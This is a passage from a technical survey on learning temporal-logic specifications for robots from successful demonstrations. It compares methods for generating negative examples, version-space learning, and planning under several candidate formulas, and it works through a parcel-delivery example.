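Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this idea on a robot arm. They trained it on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one camera position and demonstrations of another instruction filmed from a second position. The arm learned to follow the camera position and ignore the instruction, and it succeeded in 20% of trials when the researchers swapped the pairings. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75%. Using software to generate each image from the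 other camera position instead raised it to 55%.

Adding variety to the demonstrations doesn't help if the coincidence remains. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success in new combinations fell to zero, because the task could still be inferred from the position. Likewise, demonstrating in ten buildings won't help the parcel robot if the shortest corridor is the lit one in all of them.

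Sometimes the existing data already contain the necessary exceptions to a coincidence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulled books from a shelf in one of two ways, each more common with a particular background colour. Identifying the demonstrations responsible for failures and rebalancing the data gave a success rate of 84%. Rebalancing was possible only because the colour did not always match the method.

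The number of new demonstrations needed depends on how many propositions are in doubt. Varying ten of them one at a time takes ten extra demonstrations, while trying every combination takes 1,024. Varying them one at a time can miss formulas that contain "or". For example, F((h ∨ l) ∧ F d) requires the robot to visit the hall or a lit corridor before delivering. The formula still holds if the robot avoids one of these places, but not if it avoids both. A demonstration that changes all ten propositions at once can rule out many more formulas, but if it fails, it doesn't show which change was responsible.

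Holding everything else fixed is expensive on a physical robot. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared four ways of collecting contrasting runs, mostly failures, to train a reward model. The most expensive was to guide the arm by hand, return every object to its exact starting position, and replay the motion for the camera. Letting the robot act on its own cost about half as much per run, and videos of human hands and simulated runs cost even less. All four sources improved the robot's average success rate, from 40% to between 60% and 73%. Guiding by hand was best by only a small margin, so simulation may often be a sensible place to vary one proposition at a time.

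Software makes such changes much easier. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) considers the rule that a data structure is non-empty only after a call to "push". Its program tests the rule by replacing "push" with "pushAll", which also adds items, and the resulting valid run breaks the rule. Some changes are still impossible, since the structure can't report that it is non-empty before something has been added.

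Robot operators can choose where a run begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses different starting states to find features that an imitator can safely ignore, without querying the expert again. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never discards a feature that influences the expert. Similarly, starting the parcel robot beside the shelf would remove the front hall from the specification.

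Other methods get more information from the demonstrator or from general knowledge. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to teach an imitator which parts of an image matter. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer a person's intent by comparing behaviour they prefer with behaviour they do not, which requires examples of both.

A missing proposition needs a different solution. If the recipient takes one parcel through the hatch while the door is closed, that run rules out G(d → o). The learner may then return to F d, which allows the robot to leave parcels where nobody is waiting. The learner cannot express the right rule until someone adds a sensor that detects the recipient.

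## Negative examples that nobody supplied

A formula that is too weak is consistent with every successful demonstration, so a learner that sees only successes needs some other reason to reject it. Some methods create negative examples by treating unlabelled runs as violations of the intended specification, based on an assumption about the demonstrator or the recordings. Unlike the traces that Roy and colleagues generate, which only guide a search, these labels are claims about the task and can be false.

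If a program labels an acceptable run as a failure, the intended formula no longer fits the data, and the learner may discover the mistake only if someone demonstrates that run. Leaving the run unlabeled does less damage because the intended formula stays among the candidates.

### Random runs as a contrast

An agent that acts at random rarely does what a demonstrator does on purpose, so its behavior can serve as a source of negative examples. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) look for a short formula that the demonstrations violate much less than random behavior does.

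They measure violation by the steps one would have to delete from a run to make it satisfy the formula. Deleting step t adds γᵗ to the total, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. If a robot stands on a wet floor at steps 2 and 5 only, the total for its run under G ¬w is γ² + γ⁵. A yes-or-no test would not distinguish this run from one spent entirely on wet floors.

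For m demonstrations τ₁, …, τₘ, the score of a formula is

Σᵢ Viol(τᵢ) − m · Viol(random),

where the last term is the expected violation cost of an agent that chooses evenly among its available actions. Lower scores are better. The formula true scores 0, because neither the demonstrator nor the random agent can violate it.

This method does not label individual random runs as negative. Doing so would cause contradictions, because in the dry building one in eight random three-step runs is identical to the demonstration ({p}, ∅, {d}). The score assumes only that, on average, random behavior violates the specification more than the demonstrator does.

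That assumption fails for tasks that a random agent eventually completes, so the contrast with random behavior helps only for tasks that such behavior can ruin. Kasenberg and Scheutz interpret formulas over infinite runs, and a robot that moves at random in the dry building forever will eventually deliver a parcel with probability 1. The robot's violation cost under F d is therefore 0, and F d scores no better than true.

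They tested the idea in two small environments, running a genetic search 20 times in each and considering only formulas that begin with G. In the first environment, the agent can try to reach a good state but succeeds only once in 100 attempts. The intended formula was G good. The demonstrator tried at every step, but the three ten-step demonstrations contained only one visit to the good state. A score based on the states visited could not distinguish G good from G false, which no run satisfies, and G good was among the best formulas in only 2 of the 20 searches. A second score also used the demonstrator's actions, so it could reward attempts, and G good was then among the best formulas in all 20 searches.

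In the second environment, a vacuum cleaner with a limited battery was supposed to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never recovered the intended formula with either score. The formula G F roomClean was shorter, with three nodes instead of five, and scored slightly better on both. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that such simpler formulas describe the robot at least as well, because they lead to the same runs. That argument is reasonable for that room, but it doesn't help if the robot moves somewhere else. The method also needs a complete model of the environment, and the action-based search took about nine hours on average with only 77 states.

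### Altered demonstrations

A program can also take a successful demonstration and try to turn it into a failure by dropping, inserting or swapping steps. The table shows six changes to the demonstration ({p}, ∅, {d}).

| Change | New run | Still a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pickup | (∅, {d}) | no |
| Drop the delivery | ({p}, ∅) | no |
| Insert a wet floor | ({p}, ∅, {w}, {d}) | no |
| Drop the empty step | ({p}, {d}) | yes |
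| Swap the first two steps | (∅, {p}, {d}) | yes |
| Insert a delivery at the start | ({d}, {p}, ∅, {d}) | yes |

If the program labels only the first three runs as failures, the intended formula is the only one of the original eight that still fits. But without information about the task, the program can't distinguish these changes from the harmless ones. If it also labels ({p}, {d}) as a failure, none of the eight formulas fits, because all of them are true of that run.

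Process miners use a more careful version. In *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events*, Goedertier, Martens and colleagues (2009) mark points in a recorded run where a particular event supposedly could not have happened. At each position, for every type of event other than the one that occurred, their program searches the log for another run in which an event of that type followed a similar history. If there is none, the program adds a negative event of that type at that position.

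This assumes that the log is complete, so that anything missing from it is impossible or forbidden, but real logs are rarely complete. If a process contains five activities that can happen in any order, there are 120 possible runs. If the process can also repeat all five once, again in any order, there are 14,520. Goedertier and colleagues therefore let users limit how many earlier events must match, and count two histories as similar if they differ only in the order of activities that can happen in parallel.

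The parcel demonstrations show why the choice of window matters. If the program compares complete histories, it rules out a delivery directly after an opening pickup, because only the second demonstration starts with a pickup. This wrongly forbids ({p}, {d}). If the program compares only the last step, the third demonstration prevents this error, because its delivery comes directly after its pickup. But the first demonstration has a delivery directly after an empty step, so the program will allow a delivery after any empty step, even if the robot has never picked anything up.

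The driving-licence process that Goedertier and colleagues use as an example needs a longer window. Applicants take classes for either cars or motorbikes. They then get insurance and sit a theory exam, in either order, before the practical exam. The program has to look back three events to learn that someone who took car classes doesn't take the motorbike exam.

Lengthening the window produces more informative labels but also more false ones. In *Improved Artificial Negative Event Generation to Enhance Process Event Logs*, vanden Broucke, De Weerdt and colleagues try to reduce the false ones by looking for loops in the log. Their program then compares each run with variants of the other runs that add or drop repetitions or reorder parallel steps. It keeps a negative event only if none of these comparisons rules it out. The result depends on detecting the loops correctly, and the program can't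 generate a variant whose pattern never occurs in the log.

*Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things*, a 2021 paper on learning from runs that people have labelled as bad, describes the 2009 method as generating negatives in a "rather syntactical way". The method's rules use the order of events but not the reasons for it. False labels can also distort the evaluation of models that others have built. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) describes a precision measure that counts each artificial negative event a model permits as an error, so a correct model loses points for permitting acceptable behavior that the log lacks.

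### Stopping at the first success

If a demonstrator stops as soon as the task is complete, every proper prefix of the demonstration is a negative example, because the task was still incomplete at that point. The learner can find these examples without a model of the environment.

The three parcel demonstrations have seven different proper prefixes:

- (∅), (∅, ∅) and ({p})
- (∅, {p}) and ({p}, ∅)
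- (∅, {p}, ∅) and (∅, ∅, {p})

The run (∅) rules out true, G ¬w, G(p → F d) and G(d → ¬X true) because it satisfies all four. The run ({p}) rules out ¬d U p, because a pickup alone satisfies that formula. F d, F(p ∧ F d) and the intended formula remain, since all three require a delivery and none of the prefixes contains one.

This one assumption provides a lot of information. In the dry building where the robot starts without a parcel, the three remaining formulas are equivalent, so any of them is acceptable. A search for the shortest formula also no longer returns a trivial one, because F d is the only formula of one or two nodes that is true of the demonstrations and false of all their prefixes.

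The argument fails for "always" conditions. If a run satisfies G ¬w, its floor is dry at every step, so every prefix satisfies G ¬w too. Suppose G ¬w is the whole specification and someone records a robot waiting on a dry floor for three steps. The program labels the first two steps as a failure, so G ¬w no longer fits the data. The task did not become complete at any particular step, so when the recording stopped is not evidence about success.

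When a goal comes with an "always" condition, the labels are correct but provide no evidence about the condition. Let φ be F(p ∧ F d) and let ψ be G ¬w. All the demonstrations satisfy ψ, so all their prefixes do too. On each of these runs, φ ∧ ψ has the same truth value as φ, so prefix labels cannot distinguish the two formulas, however many successful runs without w the demonstrator records. The same proof works for any ψ that holds on every prefix of a run that satisfies it.

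Prefix labels can also be wrong when the specification is a pure goal. A teacher who means F(p ∧ F d) might deliver two parcels in one recording, giving ({p}, {d}, {p}, {d}). The program would label ({p}, {d}) as a failure, and the learner might conclude that the task requires two deliveries. Recording even one more step after a delivery would cause a false label, but a learner needs that step to rule out G(d → ¬X true) from successes alone. A teacher who wants both kinds of evidence could mark the moment of success and keep recording.

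### Cheaper runs that the demonstrator did not choose

If a demonstrator cares about effort, the easier runs they pass up are evidence about the specification, because they would have chosen one of those runs if it had satisfied the specification. Chou, Ozay and Berenson used this reasoning to learn temporal formulas in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), and expanded the method in *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (2021).

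The researchers assume that the demonstrator's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any successful run from the same start, where δ is a known allowance for inefficiency that they suggest estimating from repeated demonstrations. If a demonstration costs c and the lowest possible cost of a success is c\*, then c ≤ (1 + δ)c\*, so every successful run from that start costs at least c/(1 + δ). Any feasible run from there that costs less must therefore violate the specification.

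There are usually far too many cheaper runs to list, so the program looks for them only when it needs them:

1. Find a formula of the current size that is true of the demonstrations and false of every negative example so far. If there is none, increase the size by one.
2. For each demonstration, search for a feasible run that satisfies this formula and costs less than c/(1 + δ).
3. If there is such a run, add it to the negative examples and return to the first step. If there is none for any demonstration, return the formula.

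Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this loop returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. Consistency here also requires that no run satisfying the formula has too low an objective value. The proof doesn't guarantee that the formula is the intended one, and it depends on the search in the second step finding a run with a lower objective value whenever there is one.

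#### A detour around a wet floor

We can apply the loop to the three-corridor building with its shortest corridor closed. The robot starts by picking up a parcel at the shelf. It can reach the door in five moves through the wet corridor, giving ({p}, ∅, {w}, ∅, ∅, {d}), or in eight moves through the long dry one. The demonstrator takes the dry corridor. Let the cost be the number of moves, let δ be 0, and count a negated proposition as one node.

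The program first tries formulas of one and two nodes. A robot can satisfy G ¬w without leaving the shelf, so the run ({p}), which has no moves, becomes a negative example. Of the other formulas of this size that fit the demonstration, all but F d can be satisfied within one move. The shortest run that satisfies F d takes the wet corridor. It has five moves, fewer than the demonstration, so the program labels it a negative example and rejects F d.

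With three nodes, the only remaining formula, up to equivalence, is ¬w U d. It requires a delivery and a dry floor at every step before it. The shortest run that satisfies it takes eight moves, like the demonstration, so the program stops. The learner has learned about wet floors from a single success, which would be impossible even with a thousand deliveries through the dry corridor without an assumption about run length. The formula still allows wet floors after the delivery. The demonstrator stopped at the door, so the run gave no evidence about what may happen afterward.

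Now suppose that the demonstrator doesn't mind wet floors but knows that the five-move corridor has a steep ramp, which drains the battery. The recording is the same. If the program counts only moves, it labels the same run as a failure and again returns ¬w U d. This time the rule is false. In a building where the only route is wet, the robot will not deliver, even though the demonstrator would have been happy with that route.

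The method can also estimate unknown weights in the cost, such as how much battery use matters compared with distance. Either saving battery or avoiding the wet floor could then explain the detour. Since the program prefers short formulas, it could return F d and attribute the detour to the battery even if the demonstrator was avoiding the wet floor. If the demonstrator didn't know about the other corridor, no choice of weights would describe the cost correctly.

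#### How inefficiency weakens the evidence

The allowance δ reduces false labels by making the program label fewer runs as failures. In the example, the program labels the wet run as a failure only if 5 < 8/(1 + δ), which requires δ to be below 0.6. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks* used a δ of 0.7 in a test on a simulated robot arm. With that allowance, a run counts as a failure only if its cost is less than 59% of the demonstration's. The wet run would not be labeled a failure, and the program would return F d.

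If every step has a cost, the prefix argument is a special case of this one, because a proper prefix is always feasible and has a lower cost than the whole run. The program can therefore label every proper prefix as a failure when δ is 0, but only those with less than 59% of the total cost when δ is 0.7. The prefix argument can still apply when the demonstrator takes a wasteful route, as long as they stop as soon as they succeed.

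Proving that a demonstration is optimal can take a long time, so Chou and colleagues also use a weaker condition that is easier to check. If a small change to where the demonstrator visited or avoided a region would save effort, the specification must forbid that change. For example, a demonstrator who visits both region 1 and region 2 would be wasting effort if either were enough, so the condition rules out the specification "visit region 1 or region 2". Every optimal demonstration meets the condition, so it is a safe first filter.

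Orderings are harder to learn. In one example, a demonstrator visits region 1 and then region 2, which is the shortest way to visit both. The run fits "visit both" just as well as "visit 1 before 2", because an optimal demonstrator would do the same under either formula. From another starting point, the shortest route visits region 2 first. If the demonstrator still goes to region 1 first, the route is longer than "visit both" requires, and a search for shorter runs will reveal the ordering. The local condition cannot reveal it, because reversing the order is too large a change. The same difficulty appeared in a test where a robot had to collect a mug and coffee. From one demonstration, the method missed one of the required orderings.

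The method also infers where propositions hold. If a path bends as if around a corner when a straighter path would have been more efficient, the corner probably belongs to a region that the task requires the robot to avoid. Chou and colleagues report learning multi-stage tasks for a simulated arm, a simulated quadrotor, and a physical arm, with better results than earlier methods that learn from positive examples. These are individual tasks, so they show that the approach can handle realistic motion but not how often it recovers the right formula. Of the approaches that Neider and Roy compare in their survey, only this one and one other learn from successes alone.

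### Guessing labels and taking them back

The method that labels lower-cost runs as failures never revises those labels. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, treats labels as guesses. It alternates between proposing a task that fits the current labels and guessing a new label that would make the demonstrations less surprising. The tasks are finite automata rather than formulas, and the demonstrator need not be close to optimal, only more likely to choose better actions.

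The motivating example is a windy version of the lava grid. In the demonstration, the robot slips into water, goes out of its way to visit a drying tile, and then heads for a charger. One loop goes as follows:

1. The program proposes a task that fits the labels so far. Suppose this is "avoid lava and eventually reach a charger".
2. A planner calculates how likely each action would be for a robot with that task. The trip to the drying tile is surprising, because the robot could have gone straight to a charger.
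3. The program looks for the point at which a change in the value of the alternatives would do most to reduce the surprise. Here, the demonstration becomes more likely if going straight to the charger is worth less.
4. It samples a run that leaves the demonstration at that point and satisfies the proposed task. The direct route to the charger is such a run, and the program labels it as a failure.
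5. A solver lists small automata that agree with all the labels, and the program picks one at random, favoring the smallest. One possible result adds the rule that the robot must dry off between water and a charger.

The program then compares the new task with the old one on the sum of size and surprise. It keeps the new task if it is better, and sometimes even if it is worse, so that it doesn't get stuck after one bad guess. Every ten rounds it returns to one of the better sets of labels found so far. It can also guess positive labels. If the demonstrator took a risk that looks foolish under the proposed task, the program may label one of the possible outcomes a success, which helps explain the risk.

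#### Two experiments

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method in two experiments on this grid. In the first, the program received two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four tile colors. In the second, it received one incomplete demonstration, but it also started with the requirements to avoid lava and reach a charger. They compared the method with a program that tried automata in order of size, and with a version of the method that chose at random where to depart from the demonstration.

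In both experiments the method found more probable tasks than its rivals, and found them in fewer rounds. The second took fewer than six rounds. The total running times were closer:

| Method | Two demonstrations, any automaton | One demonstration, two rules known |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration Informed Specification Search | 542 s | 353 s |
| Random choice of where to leave the demonstration | 764 s | 464 s |
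| Automata in order of size | 617 s | 820 s |

The most probable automaton in each experiment included the drying rule, which is impressive given only one or two unlabeled demonstrations. Neither automaton matched the true one exactly. They differed from it mainly in what they accepted after the robot had reached a certain kind of tile, and those differences hardly affected behavior within the planner's limit of 15 steps. The researchers also simplified the problem by removing blank tiles from the examples and merging repeated colors, which biases the search toward automata that don't count steps. Two experiments on one small grid can't show how the method would perform with dozens of propositions.

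#### When the guess goes wrong

The method can label a demonstration as a failure. Suppose a robot has two commands that both hand over a parcel, and the demonstrator uses the first. To make that choice look better, the program may sample a run that uses the second command and label it as a failure. Because both commands have the same effect, the new label also marks the successful delivery as a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that the search can correct this later but that it can seriously slow the program down. To avoid this, they treat all actions at a given point as equivalent until some proposed task assigns them different values.

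Detours made for another reason are still a problem. If the parcel demonstrator avoids the ramp for battery reasons that the planner doesn't model, the long corridor is surprising under F d, and the program will probably label the wet run a failure. Removing the label wouldn't help, because the corridor would be surprising again. More deliveries by the same route would make the problem worse, since the surprise adds up over the demonstrations.

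### Comparing the five sources

| Source of negatives | Assumption | What it can rule out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | Random behavior violates the task more than the demonstrator does | Formulas that the environment satisfies anyway | Gives no credit for a goal that chance eventually reaches |
| Altered demonstrations | The recordings contain every acceptable pattern | Formulas that allow unrecorded events or orders | Forbids a harmless variation |
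| Unfinished prefixes | The demonstrator stops at the first success | Formulas that are already true before the end | Rejects a correct "always" condition |
| Cheaper runs | The demonstrator nearly minimizes a cost that the learner can model | Formulas that an easier run would satisfy | Turns a detour made for another reason into a rule |
| Conjectured labels | Better actions are more likely, and the task is simple | Tasks under which the demonstrations are surprising | Blames the task for a choice that the planner's model cannot explain |

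These labels mainly rule out formulas that are too weak. All five may fail to rule out a habit that the demonstrator follows in every run, and using lower-effort runs as negative examples may even make the habit look necessary. The object-placement study used uninstructed arrangements as a baseline for habits but did not label them as failures.

A learner can ask a teacher instead of guessing, as Roy and Huang's learner does. The method that searches for more efficient runs already finds runs worth asking about. In the corridor example, it could show the demonstrator the five-move delivery across the wet floor before labelling it. If the demonstrator accepts the run, ¬w U d is false and the detour must have had another cause. If they reject it, the learner can rule out F d without assuming anything about batteries, ramps or how hard the demonstrator was trying to save time.

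## Keeping every consistent formula or committing to one

Most of the methods described so far choose one formula that fits the demonstrations and drop the rest. A learner that has no teacher to ask and no good reason to trust guessed labels can instead keep every formula that fits and discard those that later evidence rules out. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a way to do this in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The version space is the set of all hypotheses in a class that are consistent with the examples so far.

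### The two boundaries

A version space can contain millions of formulas, but two smaller sets determine it. The strict boundary contains the consistent formulas that have no stricter consistent formula in the class. Under a size limit, these are the language-minimal formulas. The weak boundary contains the consistent formulas that have no weaker consistent formula in the class.

*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an AI textbook, states that the version space consists of everything between the two boundaries. Any formula φ between them fits every example. Each positive example satisfies a stricter formula on the strict boundary, so it also satisfies φ, and each negative example violates a weaker formula on the weak boundary, so it also violates φ.

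*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) shows how examples move the boundaries when a planner learns which conditions an action needs. Suppose the parcel robot must learn when its "hand over" command works. It records whether it is carrying a parcel, whether it is at the door and whether the lights are on. A hypothesis is a set of conditions that must all hold for the command to work.

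| Example | Strict boundary | Weak boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | The command never works | No conditions |
| Works: carrying, at the door, lights on | Carrying, at the door, lights on | No conditions |
| Works: carrying, at the door, lights off | Carrying, at the door | No conditions |
| Fails: not carrying, at the door, lights on | Carrying, at the door | Carrying |
| Fails: carrying, away from the door, lights on | Carrying, at the door | Carrying, at the door |

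The successes changed only the strict boundary, while the two failures changed only the weak one. When the boundaries meet, one hypothesis remains. Without the failures, the weak boundary would have stayed at "no conditions", because no success can contradict that hypothesis.

Among temporal formulas, `true` has the same role. If the class contains it, successes alone never move the weak boundary, and the version space never shrinks to a single formula unless the demonstrator accepts every run. Even if the demonstrator eventually shows every acceptable run, the learner is still left with the intended formula and every weaker one. On the original parcel list, these are F(p ∧ F d), F d, G ¬w and `true`.

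### Ways to store the set

The demonstrations are a compact record of the version space, since a program can test whether a formula belongs to it by checking the formula against each demonstration. But they provide no quick way to list the formulas in the version space or to find one that a proposed plan violates.

The most direct alternative is to list the formulas. Roy and Huang build formulas from smaller ones and filter the list after each new label, so they never repeat the search. Their program must also store smaller formulas that don't fit, because larger formulas that do fit may contain them. For example, p is false for two of the parcel demonstrations, but F p is true for all three.

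A solver can represent the same set without listing it. The program writes constraints whose solutions encode the consistent formulas, and asks for one solution at a time. This saves memory, but a formula has a separate encoding for each permitted numbering of its nodes, and the program has to block every one. Roy and Huang compared the two approaches on targets with three propositions:

| Size limit | Enumeration | Solver |
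|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.8 s, 350 MB | 3.0 s, 415 MB |
| 8 | 8.8 s, 702 MB | 22.4 s, 486 MB |
| 9 | 70 s, 3.4 GB (one run) | 2 of 8 runs finished within 600 s, 0.6 GB |
| 10 | not tested | 0 of 8 runs finished within 600 s, 0.7 GB |

The single enumeration run at limit 9 generated 31.4 million formulas, about eight times the average at limit 8. With the solver, finding a correct formula was much easier than showing that no different one remained. In all 16 solver runs at limits 9 and 10, the program found a formula equivalent to the target and spent the remaining time ruling out other encodings.

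Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arranged their 930 candidate formulas in a lattice ordered by implication, with arrows from stricter formulas to weaker ones. If a formula fits a set of successes, so does every formula that its arrows lead to, so the strictest formulas that fit are enough to recover the whole set. The lattice depends only on what the formulas mean, so a learner can reuse it in any building with the same propositions. Constructing it takes the most computation, because 930 formulas form about 432,000 pairs and 31.4 million form about 500 trillion. Known identities settle most of the comparisons, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out, but the number of pairs still limits the method to small classes of formulas.

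A program can also keep one formula from each equivalence class, which loses nothing if the formulas in a class have the same language. Merging formulas that agree only on the feasible traces of one environment saves more space, but it can discard distinctions that matter in another environment. In the dry building, F d, F(p ∧ F d) and the intended formula belong to one class. If the program keeps only F d, it will have no record of the rule about wet floors when the robot moves elsewhere.

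### What a learner loses by narrowing early

Roy and Huang measured what happens when a learner considers only a few of the remaining formulas. Their learner starts with ten labelled runs and guesses the smallest formula that fits them. It then takes a rival from the version space, looks for a run on which the two disagree, and asks the teacher to label it. The label rules out every formula it contradicts, including either the guess or the rival. If no run separates the two, the learner drops the rival without asking the teacher.

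One version of the learner continued until it had gone through every rival formula. Another stopped as soon as the first three rivals on its list produced no question. The main test used 16 targets in four small simulated environments, including Taxi and the office, with five runs for each target. A program that knew the target acted as the teacher.

| Order of the rivals | Correct with all rivals | Correct with three | Labels with all | Labels with three |
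|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 80 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 12.5 | 8.7 |
| Most like the guess first | 80 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Least like the guess first | 80 of 80 | 41 of 80 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| Most even split first | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 | 12.4 | 10.6 |

Stopping early saved two to four labels per run, but the learner missed the target in 16 to 40 of the 80 runs. In every failure, none of the three rivals on the shortlist led to a question, although formulas that differed from the guess remained further down. In the office, where many formulas are equivalent, the learner that took the smallest rivals first succeeded in only 5 of 35 runs.

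The "even split" order did better because it favours rivals whose test run would divide the version space roughly in half. Calculating that requires the whole version space, so even the best shortlist relied on a learner that had kept every consistent formula.

Testing the final guess on 60 random runs in the environment exposed only three of the 135 wrong formulas. Increasing the number of runs to 300 exposed all 15 wrong formulas in the environments with a locked door, but only 6 of 105 in the office and none of 15 in Taxi. The undetected formulas disagreed with the target on an estimated 0.2% of random runs or fewer. When the test runs could be arbitrary traces, 60 tests were enough to expose all 44 wrong formulas from the part of the study without environments.

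The researchers also let the teacher give hints about the kind of requirement involved, such as an ordering or a missing event. When the hints were deliberately wrong, a learner that used them only to rank the candidate formulas still identified the target in all 80 runs, while a learner that used them to exclude formulas succeeded in only 43. Correct hints used for exclusion saved an average of two labels per run, which is a small gain given the risk.

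These results are limited because the simulated teacher never made a mistake and the learner knew the target's size to within one node. More importantly for learning from successes, the teacher also rejected runs, and those rejections ruled out the weak formulas. A learner that sees only successes can't be expected to identify the target every time by keeping every consistent formula.

But it can lose the target in the same ways, and a wrong exclusion does more harm. Roy and Huang's program widens its search only when no formula in the permitted group fits the data. If that group contains a formula weaker than the target, no successful demonstration will contradict it, so the search will never widen.

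Assumptions about the demonstrator also exclude formulas. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* proves that a stronger assumption about the demonstrator's efficiency never enlarges the set of consistent formulas and may shrink it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the intended formula remains in the set, and a detour taken to save battery can exclude it.

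The experiments support keeping every consistent formula during learning, and they don't settle what to do afterwards. The learner that compared all the consistent formulas also returned a single one, but only once every remaining formula was equivalent to it. Successful demonstrations alone almost never narrow the set that far.

### Reasons to commit

Committing to one formula has the advantage that a person can read it and object to it, which nobody could do for 31 million formulas. But people are worse at such checks than engineers tend to assume. *STL* ("Surprisingly Tricky Logic", 2023) tested whether people could use temporal specifications to judge whether a system would behave safely. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy for humans to interpret, and that the experts who took part thought the specifications were more interpretable than they were. Showing people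 a few runs on which the candidate formulas disagree may be a better check than showing them the chosen formula.

Most planners accept only one formula, which is another reason to commit to one. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) shows how to plan for several at once by tracking what each formula still requires, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. For a table-setting task, the automaton for the most probable formula had 193 states, and the one for all 25 candidates had 3,025. Combining the larger automaton with the 256 possible states of the table gave a planning problem with 774,400 states.

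Most rival formulas may also be equivalent in the robot's environment, like the about 300 that Roy and Huang's learner dropped on average, and choosing among those makes no difference as long as the robot stays there. But that learner had already used rejected runs to narrow the candidates. With successes alone, many rivals are weaker formulas that allow quite different behaviour.

### Reasons to keep the set

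Choosing one consistent formula over another may make no difference in the environment where the robot learned but a large difference where it works next. If the program keeps all the consistent formulas and only some of them accept a plan, the demonstrations don't determine whether that plan is acceptable. The robot can't detect this ambiguity if the program has discarded the alternatives.

Keeping several formulas can also improve behaviour directly. Shah and colleagues gave each candidate a probability and had the robot try to maximise the total probability of the formulas it satisfied, a rule they call the minimum-regret criterion. They tested it on beliefs inferred from 30 of the table-setting demonstrations, with eight objects to place. The most probable formula left out a required ordering, and the true formula ranked fourth.

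| Formulas used | Automaton states | Correct runs out of 20,000 | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable only | 193 | 9,920 | 10,215 |
| Three most probable | 353 | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| Four most probable | 449 | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| All 25 | 3,025 | 19,997 | 1,962 |

When the robot committed to the most probable formula, it failed about half the time. Adding two more formulas removed almost all the failures, even though the true formula was still missing. A shortlist of three can therefore be enough for the robot to act well without identifying the true formula, because the listed formulas only need to include the true requirements between them.

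The vote also made the robot less flexible. When it planned for all 25 formulas, it used only 1,962 of the 6,720 acceptable orders, because it tried to obey unnecessary rules along with the real ones. This hardly matters when setting a table, but in other settings obeying an unnecessary rule could make the task impossible.

### The robot's first wet floor

Suppose the parcel robot learned from the three original demonstrations in the dry building and kept the original eight formulas. It now works in a building with a short wet corridor and a long dry one. It starts each run beside the shelf, carrying nothing. On some days the long corridor is closed.

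For the vote, we can weight each formula by how probable it makes the demonstrations, using the chance rates from the dry building and treating all eight formulas as equally likely beforehand. G(p → F d) gets about 27% of the weight and G(d → ¬X true) 18%. F d, F(p ∧ F d) and the intended formula get 14% each, ¬d U p gets 4%, and G ¬w and `true` get 3% each. In each case, the robot takes the shortest of the runs that do best.

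| What the robot acts on | Both corridors open | Only the wet corridor open |
|---|---|---|
| `true`, the shortest formula | Stays at the shelf | Stays at the shelf |
| F d, the shortest that requires a delivery | Wet corridor | Wet corridor |
| The conjunction of all eight | Dry corridor | No possible run |
| The weighted vote | Dry corridor | Wet corridor |

When both corridors are open, the conjunction and the vote produce the behavior the demonstrator wants. A single delivery through the dry corridor satisfies all eight formulas, so the robot doesn't have to identify the correct one.

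When only the wet corridor is open, the vote favors delivering across the wet floor, which satisfies formulas with 82% of the weight, over standing still, which satisfies formulas with 52%. The intended formula doesn't affect this choice. It requires both a delivery and a dry floor, so the robot violates it either way, and the vote counts the two violations equally. A demonstrator who cares about wet floors would probably much rather the robot left the parcel undelivered than crossed the wet floor.

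The remaining 18% depends on which formulas are on the list, not on evidence for a rule about water, because the demonstrations contain none. If we add F d ∧ G ¬w, which is equivalent to F d in the dry building, the share of the weight on formulas that forbid wet floors rises to 28% without any new demonstration.

The 18% is better treated as a reason to stop and ask the demonstrator whether the wet delivery is acceptable. If it is, that one label rules out G ¬w and the intended formula, and if it isn't, the label rules out the other six.

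### When no run satisfies every candidate

The conjunction of formulas that fit perfect demonstrations is never contradictory, because every demonstration satisfies it. It can still be impossible to satisfy in a new environment, as it was when the dry corridor closed. If the demonstrator meant only F(p ∧ F d), the robot refused an acceptable delivery in that case.

With a larger class, the conjunction can block ordinary deliveries too. The class of all formulas with up to seven nodes and no limit on nesting includes XXXX w → d and XXXX ¬w → d. The first says that if there is a fifth step and the floor is wet at that step, the run starts with a delivery. The second says the same for a dry floor. Both fit the demonstrations, since none has a fifth step. The formula ¬d, which forbids a delivery at the start, also fits. In any run of five or more steps, the floor is either wet or dry at the fifth,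 so the run violates one of these three formulas. The conjunction therefore forbids every run longer than four steps, and a robot that obeyed it could not work in a building where the door is farther away.

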